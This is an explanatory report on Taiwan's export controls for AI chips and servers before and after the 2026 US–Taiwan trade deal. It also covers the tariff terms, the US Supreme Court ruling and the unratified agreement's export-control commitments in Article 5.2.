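# The US–Taiwan trade deal and Taiwan's export controls on AI chips

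## How Taiwan and the United States controlled chip exports before the deal

Taiwan manufactures most of the world's advanced computer chips, and since 2022 the United States has restricted where the most powerful AI chips may be sent. In February 2026 the two sides' representative offices signed an Agreement on Reciprocal Trade, a tariff deal that also contains commitments on export controls. In October 2026 Taiwan's economy minister, Kung Ming-hsin, told Bloomberg that Taiwan planned to add AI servers and advanced chips to its own list of controlled goods, as the Taiwanese daily 自由時報 reported in *台灣出手了！龔明鑫證實：AI晶片違規輸中恐負刑責* (2026). How much the agreement influenced that plan depends partly on what each government already controlled and how closely Taiwan had followed US controls before signing it.

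### AI chips, AI servers and Taiwan's share of both

An AI chip is a processor that does many simple calculations at the same time. Training and running AI models consists mostly of such calculations. Nvidia, the best-known American designer of AI chips, has them made by Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). Other firms then combine several chips with memory, networking and cooling to make an AI server, and data centres install these servers by the thousand. Smugglers move servers as well as bare chips, and the cases that Taiwanese prosecutors brought in 2026 concerned servers, so export controls that covered only chips would leave a large gap.

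Taiwanese companies do much of the assembly too. Foxconn (formally Hon Hai Precision), Quanta and Wistron are among the largest contract makers of servers. *臺灣研擬收緊先進晶片出口管制 伺服器供應鏈啟動合規評估* (2026), from the news outlet 商傳媒, also names Gigabyte and Pegatron among the firms with a stake in the rules.

Estimates of Taiwan's share of chip production are rough. AFP's *Taiwan adds China's Huawei, SMIC to export blacklist* (2025) says Taiwan makes more than half of the world's semiconductors and almost all of the high-end ones. *Taiwan eyes curbs on AI chip sales to China* (2026), a June 2026 Bloomberg report carried by The Straits Times, says Taiwan does the "vast majority" of AI chip manufacturing. The chip industry has made Taiwan's stock market the fifth largest in the world, and officials in Taipei have been uneasy about restricting the industry.

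### The American controls

In October 2022 the United States began requiring a licence to send advanced AI chips, or servers containing them, to China. The purpose was to stop China from using Nvidia's best processors to gain a military edge. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department's export-control office, grants or refuses the licences. Whether a chip needs one depends mainly on whether its processing power exceeds a set threshold.

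That threshold is part of a larger system, which the accounting firm EY outlines in *安永稅務焦點* (2026), a newsletter for Taiwanese exporters. BIS keeps a Commerce Control List of goods and technologies, each with a classification code, and an Entity List of foreign organisations to which controlled exports need a licence. It also examines how a buyer intends to use the goods. The rules still apply after the first sale, so a company in a third country needs American permission to resell a controlled server to China.

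None of this would obviously reach a chip that TSMC makes in Taiwan and ships directly to a Chinese customer, since the chip never enters the United States. The foreign direct product rule closes that gap by applying American export law to certain goods that foreign factories make with American technology or equipment. American firms hold a commanding position in advanced chip design software and high-end chipmaking machines, which Lu (2025), in *The Biden Administration's Concrete Measures in the U.S.–China Tech War*, identifies as the source of Washington's leverage over the whole supply chain. In outline, BIS asks whether the chip is a product of American technology or equipment, and then whether its performance, buyer or destination brings it within the controls. If the answer to both is yes, the seller needs a BIS licence, wherever it is based.

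Taiwan's government accepts this in practice. In May 2026 the International Trade Administration, which runs Taiwan's export controls within the Ministry of Economic Affairs, reminded companies that the American rules had also applied to non-American firms since October 2022 and that Taiwanese firms should comply, according to a Central News Agency report by 曾 (2026), *台人涉違法銷售輝達晶片伺服器 經部籲業者勿違規*. The agency warned that other countries might sanction violators. However, BIS has no police powers in Taiwan. American officials can penalise a Taiwanese company that depends on American suppliers or customers, but they cannot search a warehouse in Keelung or detain a trader there without Taiwanese prosecutors, who need an offence under Taiwanese law to charge.

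The American rules have also shifted from year to year. In May 2025 Washington warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips, the main Chinese alternative to Nvidia's, without a licence would violate US export controls. Brandsit's *Taiwan is cracking down on the illegal export of AI servers* describes a January 2026 easing that allowed approved Chinese buyers to obtain certain American processors, including Nvidia's H200, under licence. In this field, "banned" therefore nearly always means banned without a licence, and BIS changes what it is willing to license.

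### Taiwan's Foreign Trade Act

Taiwan's own controls rest on the Foreign Trade Act, also translated as the Trade Act. In the Ministry of Economic Affairs' English text, *Foreign Trade Act* (2019), Article 11 makes free trade the default but allows restrictions on grounds such as national defence, policy or a trade agreement. Article 13 prohibits exporting strategic high-tech goods without authorisation and requires exporters to truthfully declare the end user and intended use. Under the same article, the ministry lists the goods and sensitive destinations by public notice, so it can decide which shipments are subject to the penalties set by the legislature without a new vote.

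The notice in force for most of the period was *戰略性高科技貨品種類、特定戰略性高科技貨品種類及輸出管制地區* (2022), roughly "categories of strategic high-tech goods and restricted export regions". Goods can qualify as "strategic" under it in more than one way.

The simplest way for a product to come under control is to appear on Taiwan's controlled-goods lists. One covers dual-use items (civilian goods with military uses), another covers military goods, and shorter ones apply to particular countries such as Iran and Russia. Taiwan does not belong to the international groups that coordinate export controls, but it draws on their work. BIS's *Taiwan Export Control Information* records that Taiwan adopted the European Union's dual-use and military lists in 2009. The ministry keeps them up to date. In November 2025 it proposed 18 additions covering advanced 3D printing equipment, advanced semiconductor equipment and quantum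 computers, as the Taipei Times (2025) reported. Global Trade Alert's *Update of dual-use goods and technology list and general military goods list* states that they took effect on 11 February 2026, the day before the trade agreement was signed. The three categories did not include AI chips or AI servers.

Taiwan's catch-all control, in place since January 2004, can require a permit for goods on no control list because of who is buying them or why. It covers any product whose end use or end user may be involved in making nuclear, biological or chemical weapons, missiles or similar arms. The notice lists signs that bring a transaction under the control, including a buyer on the ministry's list of foreign organisations (Taiwan's counterpart to the American Entity List), a buyer who will not state the end use, a freight company as the final recipient, or a shipping route that makes no sense.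 EY gives the example of a small bakery that orders a precision computer.

An exporter who needs a permit applies to the Trade Administration with an end-use statement and the transaction papers. Ordinary applications take three working days. If the buyer is on the ministry's list or otherwise raises doubts, more agencies join the review. According to a flow chart of the procedure, 貿易署's *戰略性高科技貨品(SHTC)輸出許可證審查作業流程圖* (2024), the agency responsible for the goods checks whether the declared use is plausible, while Taiwan's missions abroad or other agencies look into the buyer. The Trade Administration then collects their opinions and those of an American unit that assists with the checks, so American officials already had a part in these reviews two years before the trade agreement.

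The Ministry of Economic Affairs' *Regulations Governing the Export and Import of Strategic High-tech Commodities* (2023) contain a second link to American law. Under Article 17, an exporter who wants to re-export imported strategic goods must show the approval of the country they came from, if that country requires it. For a server imported from the United States, this would mean producing the BIS licence before Taiwan would grant its own permit. But the provision applies only to goods that Taiwan counts as strategic, and Taiwan did not count AI servers as strategic for most buyers.

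#### When a violation is a crime

The penalty for exporting strategic goods without a permit depends on where they go. Sending them to a restricted region without one is a crime under Article 27, punishable by up to five years in prison, a fine of up to NT$3 million (roughly US$100,000), or both. If an employee commits the offence in the course of business, the company pays a fine as well. Article 27-1 also provides for suspending the firm's import and export business for between a month and a year, or cancelling its registration as a trader.

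Article 27-2 applies to every other destination and makes the violation administrative. The Trade Administration may fine the exporter between NT$60,000 and NT$3 million, suspend its trade or cancel its registration. The maximum fine is the same as for the crime, so the two articles may differ little financially for a large company, but an individual smuggler risks prison only under the criminal one.

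The 2022 notice lists Iran, Iraq, North Korea, mainland China, Sudan and Syria as restricted regions. For mainland China, the restriction covers only twelve kinds of equipment for making semiconductor wafers, including lithography machines, etchers, ion implanters and deposition equipment, and not AI chips. The notice applies the rules for unrestricted areas to all other strategic goods sent to mainland China. EY's newsletter of January 2026 gives the same regions and the same twelve-item limit. Neither Hong Kong nor Macau is among the restricted regions, although American controls cover both.

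If the ministry had only added AI chips to the controlled-goods list, sending them to China without a permit would have become an administrative violation under Article 27-2. To make it a crime under Article 27, the ministry would also have had to widen the entry for mainland China beyond wafer-making equipment.

The ministry can issue such notices quickly. In September 2025, during a dispute over the status of Taiwan's representative offices in South Africa, it announced that exports of 47 products to that country, including chips and memory, would need prior approval, according to Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan announces tech export rules over South Africa office dispute* (2025). The government reversed the decision two days later. The foreign minister, Lin Chia-lung, said afterwards that Taiwan did not want to turn semiconductors into a weapon.

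### The listing of Huawei and SMIC

Taiwan's clearest move towards the American position before the agreement came on 10 June 2025, when the Trade Administration added 601 organisations to its list of named foreign buyers. They included Huawei, the Chinese technology group that designs the Ascend chips, and Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), China's largest chipmaker. The additions came from Russia, Pakistan, Iran, Myanmar and mainland China and brought the list to 10,844 names, according to WorldECR's *Taiwan adds China’s Huawei and SMIC to its export control list* (2025).

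News reports differed on what this required of Taiwanese firms. MLex's *Taiwan includes Huawei, SMIC on strategic high-tech export-control list* (2025) describes a permit for "controlled items" going to a listed buyer, while techpartner.news' *Taiwan adds China's Huawei and SMIC to export control list* says the requirement covers any product. The text of the 2022 notice supports the broader reading, since an otherwise uncontrolled product becomes strategic if its buyer is listed. So from June 2025, a Taiwanese company needed a permit to sell Huawei an AI chip, even though AI chips were not on any Taiwanese control list. A company that sold to Huawei in mainland China without a permit risked a fine under Article 27-2, but not a prison term.

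The ministry said it made the additions to prevent arms proliferation and for other national security reasons, and that it drew mainly on the lists of the UN Security Council and friendly countries. The additions also show American influence. According to Bloomberg's account in the Taipei Times article *Taiwan mulls curbs on AI chip exports to China* (2026), the United States had told Taiwan for years that Huawei was helping the Chinese military, and President Lai Ching-te's government reached the same conclusion itself in 2025. TrendForce's *Taiwan Adds Huawei and SMIC to Export Control List* (2025) places the listing directly after the US warning about Ascend chips in May. It also reports that the listing had little effect on Taiwanese companies, which had already scaled back business with Huawei and SMIC. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson accused Lai's party of "kneeling and ingratiating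 themselves with the US".

The listing came eight months before the two sides signed the trade agreement, so the agreement cannot have required it. The timing is weaker evidence that Taiwan acted free of trade pressure, because President Trump had introduced his country-by-country "reciprocal" tariffs in April 2025, and Lai pledged that year to address American concerns about export controls.

Taiwan and the United States cooperated on export controls long before the deal, and Taiwan had a motive to align with Washington that was unrelated to tariffs. The US State Department has paid for training in permit review, enforcement and border checks for Taiwanese officials since 2007, according to *無形技術移轉暨滴水不漏管制工作坊* (白, 陳 and colleagues, 2024), an official report on a workshop in Seoul. Taiwan's government watchdog, the Control Yuan (監察院), investigated the controls on chip exports after Bloomberg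 reported in October 2023 that Taiwanese firms were helping Huawei build chip plants. In its report, *調查報告*, the Control Yuan reasoned that much of Taiwan's semiconductor technology originated in the United States, and that Taiwan could face American retaliation if Washington came to see it as helping China advance technologically.

### The position in mid-2026

As of June 2026, a Taiwanese trader who sent restricted Nvidia chips to China without US permission broke American rules but did not, by that act alone, commit a crime in Taiwan. Taiwan's Ministry of Economic Affairs confirmed on 9 June that it was still consulting the United States on "the inclusion of advanced chips under regulatory control". It also published an updated list of named buyers at the time, as TechNews reported in *台灣強化高科技貨品出口管制，經濟部積極回應並更新實體清單* (2026). The table shows what the Foreign Trade Act and the ministry's notice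 covered at that point.

| Goods | Buyer and destination | Permit needed in Taiwan? | Penalty for shipping without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any strategic high-tech goods | Any buyer in Iran, Iraq, North Korea, Sudan or Syria | Yes | Crime: Article 27, up to five years in prison |
| Twelve kinds of wafer-making equipment | Any buyer in mainland China | Yes | Crime: Article 27 |
| Other goods on the controlled-goods list | Any buyer in mainland China | Yes | Administrative: Article 27-2, up to NT$3 million |
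| Goods on no list, including AI chips and servers | A named buyer in mainland China, such as Huawei or SMIC | Yes | Administrative: Article 27-2 |
| Goods on no list, including AI chips and servers | An unnamed buyer in mainland China, where the deal shows signs of weapons use | Yes | Administrative: Article 27-2 |
| Goods on no list, including AI chips and servers | An unnamed buyer in mainland China, with no such signs | No | None under the Foreign Trade Act |

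Most Chinese companies fell in the last row. Officials could argue that a disguised buyer or a strange route moved a shipment into the row above, since the notice lists both as warning signs, but the maximum penalty there was a fine. Border enforcement didn't help much either. Taiwan's customs service looks for controlled goods that lack a permit, and since February 2024 it has had a database of past product identifications to help, according to 監察院 (2026), the Control Yuan's summary of the government's follow-up. An AI server on its way to an unnamed buyer didn't need a permit, so this check would not catch it.

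The authorities warned prospective sellers that they might be violating American rules. If a seller went ahead anyway, prosecutors had to find some other offence, and smugglers often committed one by lying on their paperwork. The first known detentions of alleged chip smugglers in Taiwan, in May 2026, were for falsifying documents. Proving a false statement is harder than proving that a server went to China, and prosecutors could not have charged an exporter who truthfully declared the buyer and the destination.

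## The tariff deal of January and February 2026 and its legal status

Two documents make up the trade deal. The American Institute in Taiwan (AIT) and the Taipei Economic and Cultural Representative Office (TECRO) signed both because the United States and Taiwan have no formal diplomatic relations and act through these offices. The memorandum of understanding, dated 15 January 2026, covers Taiwanese investment in the United States and the treatment of Taiwanese chips under US tariffs. The Agreement on Reciprocal Trade, dated 12 February, covers tariffs, market access, purchases and export controls.

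In late November 2026, the agreement was not in force. The US Supreme Court had struck down the tariff that Taiwan had bargained to reduce, and Taiwan's government had not yet sent the text to the legislature. The United States had begun to apply parts of the memorandum.

### The January memorandum

The United States mainly gained investment from the memorandum. The U.S. Department of Commerce's fact sheet, *Restoring American Semiconductor Manufacturing Leadership Through an Agreement on Trade & Investment*, gives two separate figures of US$250 billion. According to the law firm Thompson Hine (2026), Taiwanese chip and technology companies will make new direct investments of at least US$250 billion in American chip, energy and AI production. Taiwan will also provide at least US$250 billion in credit guarantees to support additional investment by Taiwanese firms. Focus Taiwan reported that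 Taiwan's vice premier, Cheng Li-chiun, described the guarantees as "up to" US$250 billion, whereas Washington presents that amount as a minimum.

Some headlines, such as Transport Topics' *Taiwan Trade Pact Pledges $500 Billion for US Chipmaking*, added the investment and the loan guarantees together. That total mixes company spending with a government promise to repay lenders if borrowers cannot. Cheng told Taiwan Today that the government planned to guarantee up to 50 to 60 percent of loans, using a fund of US$6.25 billion to US$10 billion with a leverage multiple of 15 to 20. These numbers are consistent if the loans total US$250 billion. Half of that is US$125 billion, which a US$6.25 billion fund could back at a multiple of 20. Sixty percent is US$150 billion, which needs a US$10 billion fund at a multiple of 15. On this reading, Taiwan's government would guarantee at most US$150 billion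 of lending. The US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, expected the guarantees to help mostly small and medium-sized firms, since TSMC and other large companies would lead the direct investment.

It is also unclear how much of the direct investment is new. TSMC had already pledged US$165 billion to its American projects, and Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan commits to investing US$250 billion in U.S. chip sector* (2026) could not establish whether the memorandum counted that money again. Tom's Hardware, citing Bloomberg, says the total includes the US$100 billion that TSMC announced in March 2025. If so, only US$150 billion of the companies' share would be new. The memorandum also sets no deadline, and Cheng said the timing was up to the companies.

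The two governments disagreed in public about what the money would achieve. Lutnick wanted 40 percent of Taiwan's chip supply chain in the United States. Kung, the economy minister, replied that this would not happen even under the deal. He said his ministry expected Taiwan to still make about 80 percent of chips at 5 nanometres or below in 2036. Critics in Taiwan worried that moving production would weaken the "silicon shield", the idea that the world's dependence on Taiwanese chips deters a Chinese attack. Cheng called the investment an extension of the industry, not a relocation.

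### What the February agreement adds

Most of the obligations in the agreement fall on Taiwan. According to the Office of the United States Trade Representative's *Fact Sheet on U.S.-Taiwan Agreement on Reciprocal Trade*, Taiwan will eliminate or reduce 99 percent of its tariff barriers. The tariff schedule in AIT and TECRO's *Agreement on Reciprocal Trade* (2026) sorts American goods into categories. Some become duty-free on the day the agreement enters into force. Duties on others fall that day to a fixed rate, such as 10 percent, or to half the old duty, and duties on one group are halved in three yearly steps. Taiwan does not have to make any of these cuts until the agreement is in force.

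Other clauses require Taiwan to change rules that had kept American goods out. Taiwan must accept cars built to US federal safety standards without further tests and drop a limit of 75 imported cars per model. It must treat approval by the US Food and Drug Administration as sufficient for American medicines and medical devices, and end box-by-box inspection of American beef. It must also ban imports made with forced labour. Taiwan had previously resisted or delayed some of these changes. Several have deadlines that run from the deal's entry into force, such as six months for the car rules.

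Annex 3 lists American goods that Taiwan will help certain Taiwanese enterprises to buy between 2025 and 2029:

- US$44.4 billion of liquefied natural gas and crude oil
- US$25.2 billion of power, grid, marine, steelmaking and other equipment
- US$15.2 billion of civil aircraft and engines

The purchase commitments total US$84.8 billion. The purchase period started more than a year before the signing, so purchases from 2025 count towards the total. Under the annex, Taiwan only has to "facilitate" the purchases, and Article 6.2 makes them subject to Taiwanese law. The agreement's investment article gives no dollar amount and refers only to helping companies invest and to setting up industrial parks in the United States.

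In return, the United States promised to lower the reciprocal tariff, the extra import duty that Trump had imposed through Executive Order 14257.

### How the 15 percent rate works

The headline cut was from 20 percent to 15 percent, but the agreement also changed how the rate combines with other duties. Every product already has a normal US duty, called the most-favoured-nation (MFN) rate. The reciprocal tariff of 20 percent came on top of it. Under Annex 1 the United States would instead charge only enough extra duty to bring the total up to 15 percent:

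*extra duty = 15 − normal duty, if the normal duty is below 15 percent*

*extra duty = 0, if the normal duty is 15 percent or more*

The total duty on a Taiwanese product with a normal duty of 3 percent would therefore be 15 percent, down from 23 percent before the deal. A product with a normal duty of 18 percent would face no additional duty, so its total would fall from 38 percent to 18 percent. Taiwanese officials call this "15 percent without stacking", and the Taipei Times noted that it matched the terms for Japan, South Korea and the European Union. Equal treatment may matter as much as the rate to exporters of machine tools or textiles that compete with Japanese or Korean firms.

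Goods listed in Schedules 2A and 2B would have faced only the normal duty, with no reciprocal tariff. The formula and Schedule 2A both cite Executive Order 14257, and those citations became a problem within days of the signing.

### Why Section 232 matters more for chips and servers

The 15 percent rate never covered most of Taiwan's exports to the United States. More than 70 percent of those exports are semiconductors and information and communications products, according to an Executive Yuan (cabinet) statement carried in 東森美洲電視's *快訊／美公布14國301調查！台灣獲最低「15%不疊加」* (2026). The cabinet counts these products under Section 232, the US law that allows tariffs on national security grounds. The reciprocal tariff applied to traditional industrial and agricultural goods, which make up a little over 20 percent of the exports.

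For TSMC and companies that assemble AI servers, the important terms are therefore in the January memorandum, which promises Taiwanese chips and related products the most favourable treatment available under Section 232. According to the Commerce Department's fact sheet, as reported by Focus Taiwan in January, a company building new US capacity may import up to 2.5 times that capacity without paying the Section 232 tariff, and a preferential rate applies to anything above the quota. Once the plant is finished, the duty-free quota falls to 1.5 times its US capacity. A company building a plant for 10,000 wafers a month could thus import 25,000 a month duty-free during construction and 15,000 afterwards.

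Such a quota gives companies a reason to keep building American plants, since a firm without one gets no duty-free allowance under it. The benefit is clearer for chipmakers than for server assemblers, whose treatment depends on which products the US government counts as derived from chips.

The value of the promise also depends on a tariff that may come later. *Taiwan Secures Favorable US Tariff Terms as Semiconductor Investments Expand*, a consultancy note by Hammond-Chambers, describes the preference as applying if Washington later imposes Section 232 tariffs on semiconductors and derivative products. When Cheng presented the memorandum in January, the two sides had not settled the final rates and quotas. On 26 November the Executive Yuan said that the United States had still not put forward its measure on semiconductors and derivatives. Kung nevertheless argued that the memorandum had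 removed the tariff uncertainty for these products, as 郭 (2026) reported for Taiwan's public broadcaster in *美301產能調查出爐 對台關稅適用15%不疊加*. That seems too strong, because Taiwan has been promised terms as good as anyone's but does not yet know the rates.

The memorandum has already had effects for other goods. On 28 May 2026 the US government published caps on Section 232 tariffs for Taiwanese car parts, timber and lumber, according to Focus Taiwan's *U.S. formalizes tariff concessions for Taiwan under investment MOU* (2026). The Executive Yuan also reports concessions on drones and on the steel, aluminium and copper in aircraft parts, with the benefits phased in from May.

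### The Supreme Court ruling and the tariffs that replaced the reciprocal tariff

On 20 February 2026, eight days after the signing, the US Supreme Court ruled that Trump had exceeded his authority by imposing tariffs under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, according to a review of US tariff policy by Taiwan's central bank. The reciprocal tariff was imposed under that act, so both the old 20 percent rate and the newly agreed 15 percent rate lost their legal basis. The ruling did not affect Section 232, which is a separate law, or the memorandum's terms for chips.

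Trump immediately imposed a temporary tariff under Section 122 of the Trade Act of 1974. It added 10 percentage points to the normal duties on imports from all countries until 24 July, as TechNews' *美公布 301 調查結果，台灣適用稅率 10%* (2026) explains. For those five months, the agreement gave Taiwan's ordinary exports no advantage over other countries' exports. A product with a 3 percent normal duty was taxed at 13 percent, less than the 15 percent Taiwan had negotiated.

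To put longer-lasting tariffs in place, USTR opened two sets of investigations in March under Section 301 of the same act, which allows tariffs in response to unfair foreign trade practices. One set covered countries that fail to ban imports made with forced labour, and the other covered "structural excess capacity", meaning factories that governments encourage to produce more than the market would support.

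The forced-labour tariffs took effect on 24 July and cover 60 economies, at rates from 10 to 12.5 percent. Taiwan received 10 percent without stacking, which means the new tariff raises a product's total duty to 10 percent if the existing duty is lower and adds nothing otherwise, according to 香港中通社's *美國開徵301條款關稅 台當局稱適用10%稅率* (2026). The Executive Yuan counts 2,231 exempt products. Japan and South Korea pay 12.5 percent, so Taiwan was briefly better off than the competitors it had sought to match. Cheng said on 24 July that the rate was not final because the excess-capacity case was still open, according to Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan's Section 301 tariff rate not final* (2026).

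USTR published its findings in that case on 25 November and determined that the practices of 14 economies were unreasonable and burdened US commerce (USTR, 2026). For Taiwan it proposed a 15 percent rate without stacking, which would also include the forced-labour tariff. The public may comment until 5 January 2027, a hearing begins on 25 January, and the United States will set the final rate after that.

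The table applies each regime to four hypothetical products that have no exemption and fall outside Section 232.

| Normal US duty | Reciprocal tariff before the deal | Rate in the signed agreement | Section 122, to 24 July 2026 | In force since 24 July 2026 | Proposed on 25 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 15% | 10% | 10% | 15% |
| 3% | 23% | 15% | 13% | 10% | 15% |
| 12% | 32% | 15% | 22% | 12% | 15% |
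| 18% | 38% | 18% | 28% | 18% | 18% |

At the start of December 2026, the total US tariff on most of Taiwan's traditional exports is 10 percent, or the normal duty if that is higher. If Washington adopts its November proposal, the negotiated rate will apply instead, under a different law, which would raise the tariff on most of these exports.

The Executive Yuan acknowledged that the proposal also lists an alternative rate of 25 percent for Taiwan, less existing Section 301 duties, which would apply if USTR finds consultations with Taiwan unsatisfactory. South Korea faces the same alternative rate. The Korea Times' *US proposes tariffs over excess production* (2026), a Reuters report, describes the general structure as headline rates of 20 to 40 percent, capped at lower levels for countries with concluded or pending trade deals. Taiwan's government said it was confident that both sides would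 keep to 15 percent, which it called the lowest tier. However, Reuters reports a cap of 10 percent for Singapore, so Taiwan's terms may not be the best on offer.

### Why the agreement is not in force

Under Article 7.5, each side must notify the other in writing once it has completed its internal procedures, and the agreement takes effect the day after the later notification. Taiwan's procedures include review by the legislature, according to USTR's February fact sheet.

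The legislature has not begun that review because the government has not submitted the agreement. At a press conference on 26 November covered by the news site Newtalk, Cheng said that Taiwan was waiting for the United States to finish the excess-capacity case. The cabinet will send the agreement and the memorandum to the legislature together once Taipei has confirmed that it keeps the 15 percent rate without stacking. Cheng gave no date and said that the schedule depended on the American procedure. Without the legislature's review, Taiwan cannot give the notification that Article 7.5 requires, so the agreement cannot be in force, whatever the United States has done.

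Kung said at the same event that after the deal enters into force, Taiwan would still have to amend its tariff laws before American cars could enter duty-free. The US hearing does not start until 25 January, so all of this falls in 2027 at the earliest. Taiwan's government does not expect to renegotiate first. The two sides need not sign the documents again, according to 三立新聞網's *美國301關稅是什麼？* (2026).

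The parties have so far argued mostly about the tariff cases, not about individual articles of the agreement. On 25 November, days before Taiwan's local elections, the opposition Kuomintang and Taiwan People's Party warned that the economy must not suffer because of the campaign, and told the government to handle the American findings carefully and respond quickly. President Lai's Democratic Progressive Party answered that the agreement and memorandum had already fixed the rate at 15 percent without stacking, and was optimistic about the investigation. *在野籲謹慎應對美301調查報告 政院：有新進度將說明* (應, 2026) reports both positions. The two opposition parties together hold a legislative majority, so the government needs some of their votes to complete the review.

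Taiwan has begun to act on some of the agreement before it enters into force. In June 2026, after the United States proposed the forced-labour tariffs, the cabinet announced a review mechanism to restrict imports linked to forced labour, according to Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan to restrict forced labor-linked imports after U.S. tariff proposal* (2026). Article 3.9 of the agreement calls for such a ban. Cheng later attributed the 10 percent rate to Taiwan's commitment in the agreement, and the US notice exempted some products from Taiwan and several other economies to encourage them to carry out their bans. Taiwan is waiting, however, to change its car tariffs. Cheng said the ministries have prepared for American cars but will admit them on the new terms only after the legislature has acted and the agreement is in force.

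The agreement has therefore influenced policy on both sides before being ratified. Taiwan adopted one of its commitments early, when the United States threatened a tariff over the same issue, and received a lower rate. It has withheld the tariff cuts, which it can still use to press the United States to keep its side of the agreement.

### Should Taiwan still keep its side?

One argument for reopening the deal, or at least for slowing down, is that Taiwan agreed to open its market and support very large investments in exchange for relief from a tariff that the Supreme Court then found unlawful. Since July, Taiwan's ordinary exports have faced a tariff below the agreed rate, even though Taiwan has ratified nothing. If the November proposal takes effect, Taiwan will have to cut 99 percent of its tariff barriers while most of its traditional exporters pay higher tariffs than they do now.

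The agreement's text also gives Taiwan little protection. The formula in Annex 1 limits the additional duty under Executive Order 14257 and does not mention Section 301. Under Article 7.4, nothing in the agreement prevents either side from imposing additional tariffs to remedy unfair trade practices or protect national security. On a literal reading, even the alternative rate of 25 percent would probably not breach the agreement.

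Signing the deal did not spare Taiwan from an adverse finding. 張 (2026), in *美301調查出爐！對台稅率最高15% 貿易代表署列台灣｢不合理行為及政策｣*, lists USTR's complaints, including state-led research, industrial clusters, financing schemes for favoured industries, weak protection of workers and past purchases of Russian raw materials under US sanctions. Some of these complaints are in tension with the memorandum, in which Washington welcomes Taiwanese government finance and industrial clusters as long as the factories are in America. Gundermann (2026), in *USTR's Overcapacity Findings*, argues from outside Taiwan that the proposed tariffs will hurt efforts to solve global excess capacity, but this is not advice to abandon the deal.

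The argument for keeping the deal is that the ruling changed the legal basis of American tariffs without ending them. Jamieson Greer, the US Trade Representative, said of the negotiated rates, "We're sticking to that in terms of our proposals." The documents that contain Taiwan's 15 percent rate also contain the 25 percent alternative, so Taiwan would risk the higher rate by walking away. Taiwan's cabinet has taken this view since the ruling. According to the central bank's review, the aim is to use the agreement and memorandum to secure the best available treatment under any future tariffs. Business seems to agree. The Chinese National Federation of Industries, Taiwan's main manufacturing lobby, urged the government to deliver what it had negotiated, though its secretary-general, Lu Cheng-hua, complained that companies faced constant changes.

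The proposed excess-capacity tariffs would exempt semiconductor products, so the dispute over 10 or 15 percent is secondary for the industry that earns most of Taiwan's export income. The Section 232 tariff on chips, which Washington has not yet issued, matters more. The United States has kept a great deal of discretion over it. USTR says in its fact sheet that the preferential treatment takes into account Taiwan's "economic and national security alignment" with the United States. Under Article 5.4 of the agreement, the United States will also consider how well Taiwan has carried out the security section, including its export-control commitments, when deciding on tariff exceptions and other favourable treatment.

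Taiwan loses little by delaying its tariff cuts until it knows the final Section 301 rate, as Cheng has chosen to do. Either side can also leave the agreement later on six months' notice under Article 7.6. Delaying the security commitments is riskier, because the United States could respond by changing how it treats Taiwanese chips even before the agreement enters into force.

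## The export-control commitments in Article 5.2

Article 5.2 sets out the agreement's export-control commitments in ten paragraphs, all of which place duties only on Taiwan. TECRO takes on each duty through the cabinet's Office of Trade Negotiations. Article 1.1 extends these duties to any other Taiwanese authority with power over the matter, so they also apply to the Ministry of Economic Affairs, the customs service and prosecutors.

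The US government did not draw attention to these commitments. USTR's *Ambassador Greer Oversees Signing of U.S.-Taiwan Agreement on Reciprocal Trade* (2026), which links to the official text, mentions supply chains but not export controls. USTR's fact sheet refers only to stronger "economic and national security cooperation".

None of the paragraphs in Article 5.2 sets a deadline, although other articles do. Taiwan has six months from entry into force to accept American approval of medicines, three years to ban recruitment fees for factory and fishing workers, and five years to reform its union laws. Article 5.2 would bind Taiwan as soon as the agreement takes effect, which would happen unusually quickly once both sides have completed their procedures. *Mapping Digital Trade Provisions* (2026), a comparison by the American technology trade association CCIA, found that most similar agreements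 take effect between five and 90 days after the last notification, while those with Cambodia and Taiwan do so almost immediately.

The table covers the six paragraphs on export controls themselves. The agreement does not specify what kind of legal change each duty needs, so the last column is based on what the Foreign Trade Act lets the ministry do by notice and what would require amending the Act.

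| Paragraph | What Taiwan must do | How specific the duty is | What would probably meet it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Keep a robust control system, align with US controls and prevent backfilling | Broad: names no goods or countries | Changes to lists and notices, repeated as US rules change |
| 2 | Issue additional rules against diversion to covered nations | Names types of goods and, through a US statute, four countries, but no technical thresholds | A ministry notice |
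| 3 | Align its rules with US rules, particularly the foreign direct product rule | Names the rule but not the method | A notice for goods leaving Taiwan, a statute for anything wider |
| 4 | Enforce by administrative and criminal means | Names both kinds of enforcement but no minimum penalty | A notice that extends the existing crime to more goods |
| 5 | Start legal reforms on catch-all controls and intangible technology | Names both gaps but promises only a start | A bill, and perhaps a notice for part of it |
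| 6 | Cooperate and consult on restricting dealings with organisations on US lists | Names three lists but no required result | Regular consultations |

### The duty to align

The first commitment in paragraph 1, to "maintain an effective and robust export control regime", is easy for Taiwan to meet. Taiwan must also strengthen its cooperation with the United States through existing multilateral export-control groups, but it does not belong to those groups, so it can do little more to meet this commitment than keep following their lists.

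The more demanding part of the paragraph requires Taiwan to align with the export controls in force in the United States and to ensure that nobody backfills or undermines them. Backfilling means selling a customer goods that another country's controls bar its own firms from selling to that customer. If the United States barred American firms from supplying an etching machine to a Chinese factory, a Taiwanese firm that sold the factory an equivalent machine would be backfilling.

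American controls change often, and the words "in force" probably oblige Taiwan to keep up with them. The drafters could have limited the duty to controls in effect on the day the agreement enters into force by using the word "existing", which Article 1.2 defines that way, but they did not. It is less clear what Taiwan must do when BIS loosens a control, as it did in January 2026 for Nvidia's H200. A stricter Taiwanese rule would not match the American one, though it would not undermine it.

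Paragraph 3 repeats the duty to align and singles out the foreign direct product rule on semiconductors and related technology. That rule already applies to Taiwanese companies under American law, so it isn't obvious what Taiwan would add by aligning with it. The simplest way to align would be to require a Taiwanese permit before any chip or server covered by the American rule leaves Taiwan. Taiwan could also make a BIS licence a condition of its own permit, as it already does for some re-exports of imported goods. The most ambitious option would be for Taiwan to adopt its own version of the rule and claim authority over goods that foreign factories make with Taiwanese technology. That would probably need a new statute, because the Foreign Trade Act's permit system covers goods leaving Taiwan.

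Paragraph 3 does not specify which of these applies. *Taiwan eyes US FDPR alignment to block AI transshipment* (Chuang, 2026) reported in November that the ministry planned to align local regulations with the rule under the agreement. The stated aim was to keep Taiwan from becoming a transshipment loophole, which suggests that Taiwan would require permits for goods leaving its territory rather than claim authority over foreign factories.

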